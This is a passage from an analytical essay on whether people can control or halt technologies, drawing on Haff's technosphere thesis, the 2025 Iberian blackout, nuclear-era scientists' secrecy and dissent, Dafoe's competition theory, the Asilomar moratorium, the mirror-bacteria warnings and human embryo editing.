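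Haff's best evidence is how much people depend on the technosphere. He estimated that without it the world's population would fall to about 10 million (Mendes 2021, *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*). But people can depend on a system that isn't autonomous, as a diver depends on an air hose. The rule of performance also gives people some power, because a system that needs their work is vulnerable if they withhold it together. In the winter of 1973–74 British coal miners first refused overtime and then went on strike, and the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week.

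One defender of Haff in Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* points out that when part of a power grid fails, a swarm of people and machines gets it working again, as if the grid were repairing itself. The grid only appears to repair itself, since repair crews have employers and wages, which explain what they do. Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) similarly objects that Haff treats labor as a natural process like metabolism and so hides its politics.

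The most detailed reply to Haff is *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017), by Donges, Lucht and colleagues. They accept that people who have invested in fossil fuels will resist losing their money, and that one person cannot redirect a global system. But they argue that institutions can, through an ability they call macro-agency, which arises from the actions of connected individuals and does not require a separate collective will. Their examples are the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power. Both are real cases of collective control, but fairly favorable ones, because manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs and Germany had other power stations to rely on.

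Donges and colleagues also object that if Haff were right, setting goals for sustainable development would be futile. That consequence would be unwelcome, but it is not evidence against his view. In *Technosphere* (2023), Haff replies that physical necessity limits which goals people can achieve. This answers the objection about goals but does not address the examples of the ban and the reactor closures. He now defines "autonomous" as "largely beyond human control", which is weaker than it sounds, because something can be largely beyond control and still stop when a government bans it.

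Haff adds a rule of agency, under which every system has the purpose of ensuring its own survival, without needing consciousness or intentions. But if every system has this purpose, even a river, then having it doesn't show that the technosphere is an agent. As for acceleration, Haff argues that energy use tends to grow because a system has more ways of using more energy than of using a fixed amount, as long as reserves are abundant. Yet Britain's electricity use has fallen since the mid-2000s, partly because equipment became more efficient and partly because some heavy industry closed or moved abroad. World consumption has kept rising, and data centers are now adding to it, so Haff may be right about the trend. But his counting argument doesn't show that the trend has to continue.

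### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, identifies this as the first blackout in Europe to result from excessive voltage.

In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth without doing any work. Engineers call this reactive power. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. That morning the Spanish and French operators noticed oscillations in the grid and followed an agreed procedure to damp them. The procedure worked, but it left some lines more lightly loaded. The voltage rose, though it was still within the permitted range.

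At 12:32:57 generators near Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Generators producing another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed a second later by 928 megawatts in several provinces. These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the others and made further disconnections more likely. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, as their designers intended, but they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. The three losses came to about 2,000 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost, according to Digital Substation. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

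Nobody controlled the grid during those seconds. Spain's operators had large coils, called shunt reactors, that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic devices at the power stations acted fast enough, but each was designed to protect its own equipment. This is a problem for Haff's rule of agency, since the parts protected themselves and the whole collapsed. He could answer that the relevant whole was the European grid, which kept running almost undisturbed after losing Iberia.

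Most of the causes the panel found were rules and settings that people had chosen. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines designed for 400, which left little margin before generators disconnected; Portugal allowed 420. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations did not meet their requirement to help control the voltage, and they faced no penalty. The rule for solar and wind plants was presumably harmless when there were few of them, so Collingridge's dilemma may apply to it.

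Regulators, governments and operators jointly hold the power to redesign the grid, and they need far longer than 24 seconds to use it. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* records that the panel investigating the blackout had 49 members, met 16 times and took ten months. The panel could not impose anything or assign blame. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that it made 23 recommendations, most of which grid operators can carry out with existing technology, and that the Spanish government had already taken several measures of its own by then.

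Spaniards also disagree about a larger redesign. The blackout raised doubts about the country's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear power stations, but the government denied that these policies had made the grid vulnerable, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel blamed a combination of factors, so its report doesn't fully support either side. It recommended, among other things, updating the automatic defenses to handle fast changes in voltage. People would choose the settings in advance, and machines would still respond when the voltage rose.

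## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1950: scientists who tried to stop a weapon

The physicists who first suspected that uranium could be used in a bomb had months to act, whereas the operators of the Spanish grid had seconds. There were also so few of these physicists that one person could write to most of those who mattered. This was an unusually good opportunity for an individual to stop a technology, if that is ever possible.

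### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933. He realized that if a neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two more neutrons, these could do the same to other nuclei, starting a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and suspected him of wanting to make money, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

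In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Nobody knew whether fission released enough new neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a possibility he thought unlikely and Szilard by assuming the worst.

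On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He said physicists might have to withhold their results, and that he would send a cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing by the middle of March, just as German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian, wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay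 printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised support. The editor of the *Physical Review* and a competing group in Washington joined in, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that the plan would work.

Joliot replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported on neutrons that the Washington group had seen. Szilard explained that those neutrons were of a different, harmless kind. Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

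He had several reasons. He believed in open science, and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. The group also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible promoters were two refugees. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written. They assumed physicists everywhere were working on the same problem, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. The two laboratories could therefore have kept the result secret for a while, but each expected somebody else to publish it.

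In April Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5. The paper led a British physicist to warn his government, and German physicists wrote to two of their ministries. It is hard to say how much time the pact would have gained, but it might have been only months. The discovery of fission was already public, German physicists could measure the neutrons themselves, and scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway when war began in September.

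### Censorship by mail

That summer Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German research. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts that the letter also urged an American effort in response. Szilard was trying to keep the bomb away from Hitler, and he turned against its use only when Germany was no longer a threat. His early campaign is therefore better evidence about whether one person could redirect the technology than about whether one person could stop it.

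The government committee that followed did very little. At a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on reactors, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, the first step in the process Turner had described. They had not noticed the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

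Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, imposed the censorship that Szilard had wanted. As chairman of a subcommittee at the National Research Council, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed sensitive papers around privately and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within a few weeks, and without any government order, important American work on fission had stopped appearing in print. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

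Breit's offer resembled the one Szilard's friends had made in 1939, since both protected the authors' claim to be first. But Breit had an official position, and he was writing while the German army was defeating France. He also had less to organize, because European scientists in the countries at war had already gone quiet. Scientists had together gained the control that one of them had failed to gain alone, though only over what they published.

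### What the graphite result was worth

One of the secrets may have affected the war. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper" at the idea of hiding this, but a senior colleague at Columbia finally asked him to keep it secret. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite made by Siemens and decided that carbon was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart therefore thinks that publishing the American measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

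Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German program, later blamed Bothe's experiment for the failure. Park, Herzele and Koeth think this was unfair (*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, 2024). Physicists on both sides had underestimated how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made its absorption look about 20 percent larger than it was. After correction, Bothe's graphite absorbed about 2.4 times as many neutrons as pure carbon would, while the American samples absorbed 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. Heisenberg thought that air between the blocks had spoiled the measurement, but just 1 percent of air would have more than doubled the absorption.

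Most of the difference came from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe had tried to allow for impurities by burning some of the graphite and testing the ash. But some boron escapes during burning, which nobody fully understood until the 1950s, so he attributed its effect to the carbon. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron several months later, but Bothe apparently never heard of it directly. American manufacturers could use an exceptionally pure raw material from Pennsylvania, while Siemens had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940.

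Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was mistaken about carbon but right that German graphite was impractical. Physicists have disagreed about the second point, since a reactor of the right size might have worked even with that graphite. If the Americans had published, the Germans would have known that impurities were the problem and that purer graphite was worth looking for, though they would still have had to find it. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, so the secrecy may have hindered Germany, though probably less than Weart supposed.

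### What the silence told Georgy Flerov

The Germans seem to have learned little from the American silence. One of the German physicists the Allies captured in 1945 apparently expressed surprise to Heisenberg that they had known nothing about the American preparations, according to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Looking through recent foreign journals, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin recommending a Soviet bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The Nuclear Museum records that he also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the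 Soviet project.

Flerov was right, but Stalin's government had better sources. Soon after the German invasion in June 1941, Soviet spies reported that Britain and the United States were starting large efforts to build a fission weapon. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, credits these reports with raising the Kremlin's interest in its own nuclear scientists. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had already urged military work on atomic energy, citing recent research published mostly abroad. Maslov had learned from what foreign physicists published, and Flerov from the fact that they had stopped, so by this time neither openness nor secrecy would have kept the Soviet Union out of nuclear weapons work.

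### Dissent inside the project

The American bomb project came to employ more than 100,000 people. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined it at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany was not seriously building one, he left. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers told him not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. He had almost no control over the project beyond his own part in it, and the work continued without him.

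His reason for leaving also weakens the idea that a race with Germany forced the Americans to build the bomb. By 1942 the German army had decided not to attempt one on an industrial scale, so for most of the project the Americans were competing with what they feared Germany might be doing.

Once the main problems at the project's Chicago laboratory were largely solved, its scientists had time to think about what would follow. According to CERN Courier, they warned officials that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret and that many countries could make one if they had the material. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck argued against a surprise attack on Japan, which it thought would start an arms race and destroy the trust that countries would need to control nuclear energy together. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior scientists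 advising the government, including Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

In July 1945 Szilard sent President Truman a petition with 70 signatures, asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it. Scientists also disagreed about how the bomb should be used. In a poll of 150 scientists in Chicago that month, 46 percent favored a military demonstration in Japan before full use of the weapon, and 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States. Another 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective.

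After the war, many of the project's scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to *A tale of openness and secrecy* in Physics Today. In the fall of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish an account, which displeased the War Department. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, which supports the scientists' forecast of an arms race. The test doesn't prove that they were right about secrecy, because spies had helped the Soviet Union.

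### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 led some American officials and physicists to call for a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, consulted its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. At the end of October, all eight members present opposed the program. Six wrote that the country should never produce such a weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

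Unlike Szilard in 1939, these scientists held official positions, and the government had asked for their opinion. Three of the agency's five commissioners agreed with them. But the military, important members of Congress, and physicists such as Teller and Lawrence wanted the weapon. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on it would continue. By one official's account, he had asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said there was no choice. Fermi later helped with the calculations at Los Alamos.

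The advisers' answer to Truman's argument was that if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later argued that the country could have waited and still caught up soon after a Soviet success. But the Soviet Union might not have held back in return. Andrei Sakharov, a Soviet physicist who was already working on the hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken an American pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955.

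### Competition as the missing cause

Truman's reason for going ahead is the starting point of a general theory, which Dafoe set out in 2015 in *On Technological Determinism* and called military-economic adaptationism. According to the theory, people can decline to use a new technology, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, Dafoe repeated the old saying that technology merely opens a door and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". By then he worked for Google DeepMind, one of several AI companies in this kind of competition.

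This table illustrates the idea with invented numbers for two countries deciding about a weapon. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to country A, and the second is its value to country B.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. So A does better by building in either case, and so does B. They end up with 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 if both had refrained. Dafoe's theory doesn't require governments to reason like this. Some may refrain on principle, but a country that keeps getting 0 while its neighbor gets 4 will lose power, and in the long run most of the powerful countries will be those that built.

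In the disagreement about the hydrogen bomb, Oppenheimer's committee was in effect disputing the table's payoff of 0 for a country that refrains while its rival builds. If that country still has enough atomic bombs to be safe, its payoff might be 2, and refraining would then be better than building.

Agreements can change the numbers too. Suppose inspectors would catch a country that builds alone, and the resulting sanctions would reduce what it gets from 4 to 2. That is less than the 3 it gets by refraining, so mutual restraint becomes stable as long as each side expects it from the other. But if both build, nobody is left to impose sanctions, and neither will want to stop first.

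Dafoe thinks that whether technology looks determined depends mainly on the scale at which people study it. A historian who reads Joliot's cables sees people who could easily have decided differently. Someone who compares all the major powers over a century sees that those able to build the bomb mostly did. Both can be right. Dafoe complains that sociologists who studied single decisions closely dismissed claims their methods could not test about the larger pattern.

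This is a better explanation than Ellul's because it identifies what makes people adopt the efficient method and when the pressure to do so should be weak. But a defender can explain away any awkward case by moving to a larger scale. If one country gives up a weapon, he can say the theory applies to regions, and if a whole region does, that it applies to the world. To make the theory testable, he has to name the scale in advance.

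### Two centuries of competition

Established industries often lobby governments to block new technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that governments are less willing to give in when they fear other countries, and that they have more to fear when power is spread among many countries than when a few dominate. Milner and Solstad tested this argument on 20 technologies, such as railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008.

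They measured each country's share of the world's power, π, from its population, city population, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. With *n* countries, the concentration of power is

√[(Σπ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

which is 0 if all countries are equally powerful and 1 if one of them has everything. At the average concentration of 0.28, the use of a technology per person grew by about 4.3 percent a year. When concentration was 0.24, the model predicts growth of 5.6 percent, which is about 31 percent faster. The effect was larger than those of war, civil war or a comparable change toward democracy.

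These results support Dafoe's general point that competition speeds up the adoption of technology, and they cover far more cases than any history of a single invention. They are weaker evidence about cause, because the analysis has more than 80,000 observations but only one value for the concentration of power in each year, and the world wars disrupted power and technology at the same time. The measure of power also includes steel and energy, so new technology can change concentration as well as respond to it. To address this, Milner and Solstad tested whether changes in concentration came first, and they report that these changes helped predict later changes in adoption.

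Most of these technologies are also useful in peacetime, unlike nuclear weapons. Milner and Solstad mention that during the Cold War, when power was highly concentrated, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Competition drove both countries to build enormous arsenals, but their dominance made it easier to keep others from doing the same.

### Countries that gave up the bomb

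More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Sweden dropped its weapons program in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union, and Libya abandoned its program in 2003.

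The simple version of the table does not predict this. Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons decades ago and have prospered without them. One reason is that the United States promised to defend them, so their payoff for refraining was not 0. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added inspections, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to end their programs. South Africa gave up its bombs as the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. Dafoe's theory is consistent with all of these cases, since it predicts restraint where competition is weak or somebody else provides protection.

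Other cases fit the grimmer version. Russia, which had promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for the warheads, invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Keeping the warheads might not have protected Ukraine, because Moscow controlled the codes needed to use them. Libya's ruler was overthrown and killed in 2011 after a NATO air campaign. No major power has given up its nuclear weapons, which may be the strongest evidence for Dafoe's theory at the scale it was meant to explain.

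There is good evidence that no scientist could stop the bomb. Szilard, Rotblat and Oppenheimer's committee tried by different means, and each time the work went on. Biologists later had more success in halting some of their own research. Governments could stop their own weapons programs, as Sweden and South Africa did, and Truman could have refused to develop the hydrogen bomb. But he could not have stopped the Soviet program by stopping his own. Stopping both required the two governments to act together, which they began to do seriously only in the 1960s. Their later agreements helped reduce the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

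New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021, so it ended in February 2026. China was never a party to it and has built up several hundred warheads. Any successor that includes China will be harder to negotiate, because the United States may not accept a limit equal to Russia's if Russia and China could act together.

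## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: research that scientists halted

In 1974 a committee of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop doing certain experiments, and they did. Szilard had earlier asked physicists only to stop publishing, and at first he failed. The biologists had an easier task because no general or president was urging them to continue, but their pause is still the best evidence that scientists can halt their own research.

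### From a phone call to Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus was known to cause tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg consulted other scientists, found that nobody could rule out the danger, and put off the experiment.

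Berg controlled only his own experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June were worried, and the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote an open letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, his committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an international meeting.

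In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". According to Time's *Doomsday*, one type involved animal tumor viruses, and the other would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium was "universally observed".

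The meeting took place at Asilomar, on the California coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Time reported that 134 scientists attended, while the National Library of Medicine gives the number as 150. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium. Most of the others agreed to replace it with a scale of precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and scientists doing risky work were to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments should still wait.

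In June 1976 NIH turned these ideas into guidelines that set four levels of laboratory security, from an ordinary bench to a sealed room with airlocks, and prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous. NIH paid for much of American biomedical research, and a scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose his grant.

NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed no special approval. By then, researchers had found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. Two NIH scientists, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, had also put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and found that the living bacteria did not infect mice. Nobody had this reassuring evidence in 1974, so it does not prove that the pause was unnecessary.

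### Few laboratories and a short wait

Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, which made it much more likely that all of them would comply with a halt. If each laboratory had a 99 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* laboratories complied would be 0.99^*n*. That is about 90 percent for ten laboratories, but about 0.004 percent for a thousand.

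Cohen and Boyer, the people best able to break the moratorium, both signed the letter asking for it. Cohen also had the most useful plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and he asked scientists who wanted it to promise not to use it for the worrying experiments.

The work depended on public money. A biologist who defied Berg's committee would have had to explain herself to the agency that decided on her next grant, and she could hardly have published the result unnoticed. Nobody was making money from the technique yet. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) says that it had no practical application yet but was expected to have some. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech only a year later. If the hazards had come to light in 1980, investors would have had a strong interest in whether the work was judged safe.

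The moratorium also required little of biologists. It covered two types of experiment, and they could continue the rest of their work. It lasted about seven months, and they knew from the start that a conference would discuss how to resume. If laboratories are compared to the two countries in the weapons race, one that complied lost very little even if a rival cheated.

"Universally observed" can only describe laboratories that worked in the open. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret program to apply the new biology to weapons. Its scientists later used genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, close to what Berg's committee had feared. Dafoe's theory of military competition would predict this. The biologists could restrain each other because they were competing for discoveries and grants, but they had no influence over an army that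 expected a military advantage.

### Who decided what counted as a risk

The organizers of Asilomar largely confined the discussion to accidents, such as a bacterium escaping down a drain. They left aside biological weapons and the deliberate alteration of human genes, two of the most serious uses of the technique, so the agreement covered neither. This narrow scope probably made agreement possible, since the participants would not have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering in four days.

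Critics objected to who took part as well as to what was discussed. Berg's committee consisted of leading molecular biologists and biochemists from the field it was judging. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work, but complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. NIH then wrote the rules for research that it also funded. Congress considered several bills that would have given that job to someone else, but biologists lobbied against them and none passed.

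The criticism is fair, but there is some evidence that outsiders would have decided much the same. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, who spent months hearing both sides. The board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed early in 1977. Since the council could stop the research and let it resume, scientists were not the only ones who controlled it.

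### A warning about bacteria that don't exist

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but some scientists had the long-term goal of doing so, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror cells might produce useful medicines.

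In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). The group included two Nobel laureates and several people who had wanted to create such organisms. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had worked toward mirror cells. She told Scientific American that she could list the remaining steps, and that none depended on a breakthrough that might never come (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

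The 38 scientists argued that immune systems might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, because they recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and amoebas that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it either. It could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and perhaps plants. Scientists could design it to depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that someone with moderate training could later remove such a safeguard.

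The danger is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that a mirror bacterium would find less to eat, because many nutrients would have the wrong shape for it. British government advisers noted that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, and the decisive experiment would be to make one. In recombinant DNA research, Martin and Rowe could test the feared organism in a secure laboratory, but for mirror bacteria scientists can safely test only parts of the argument, such as how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules.

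Other scientists have mostly accepted the warning. In February 2025, fifty years after Berg's meeting at Asilomar, another meeting took place there. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Berg's letter had asked for a pause until a discussion had taken place, but the new statement has no end date and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

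Organizers planned further conferences for Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy institute, reported that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety had examined the warning and supported its main findings. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Mirror Life*, said the organisms were at least a decade away and called for international "red lines" well before then. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

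Scientists broadly agree that work on single mirror molecules should continue, since these can't reproduce, but they have not agreed on where harmless chemistry ends and building an organism begins.

The firmest official step so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to this category. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to another footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. The policy still mostly allows purely computational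 work.

It is unclear how complete the halt is. The two scientists in Think Global Health wrote, apparently in the spring of 2025, that as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary in Homeland Security Newswire of a later RAND report, mentions that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. These may be laboratories that have since stopped. The summary also warns that such work has few reliable early signs, so an outsider could easily miss it.

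The report, by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at the RAND research institute, proposes that the United States begin with its scientific rivals, above all China. It rejects secrecy because the materials and skills are available all over the world. Szilard took the opposite approach because he thought his side needed the weapon before its enemy had it. A country gains nothing by being first to make mirror bacteria if they would infect its own people too. If the weapons table were redone for mirror bacteria, building alone would be worth less than refraining, so refraining would be the better choice even without inspectors. That holds only for governments that believe the warning. A government that thought it could control the organism would face a choice more like the one in the original weapons table.

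### He Jiankui's experiment

Scientists at an international summit in December 2015 also warned that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited human embryo before the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter, chaired the summit. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Baltimore called this a failure of self-regulation by scientists. A third child with edited genes was born later.

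Most of the conditions that had protected the recombinant DNA moratorium were missing when He Jiankui edited human embryos. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, which he used, and fertility clinics around the world could implant an embryo. His result was the birth of the children, so he didn't need a journal to accept his work. Several American scientists knew of his plans but did not make them public. Szilard and Rotblat had found that they could not stop a technology alone, but He Jiankui was able to break a halt that nearly everyone else observed.

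A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. Nobody has since announced the birth of another gene-edited child. The punishment could not undo his edits to the three children's genes, which they may pass to their own children, but it probably deterred imitators.

Several companies now want to do legally what He did in secret. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, and reports that Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has started another company, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos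 is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes its New York laboratory, where scientists test gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos.

American law lets these companies do research with private money but doesn't let them start a pregnancy. Every year, Congress renews a provision that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would involve starting one. Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to drop the provision.

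Some patients support her. One couple told NPR that they had given Origin three embryos and invested in it, because the wife carries a mutation that causes colon cancer and had most of her large intestine removed at 13. Many such couples could instead use in vitro fertilization and choose an embryo without the mutation, but this couple had tried that for years and lost the only pregnancy that resulted. No comparable group of people is waiting for mirror bacteria.

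Newer editing methods are more precise, but most scientists still think it is too early to use edited embryos. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge worries that a company in a hurry will make a mistake that sets the field back. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules, where an American ban would not apply.

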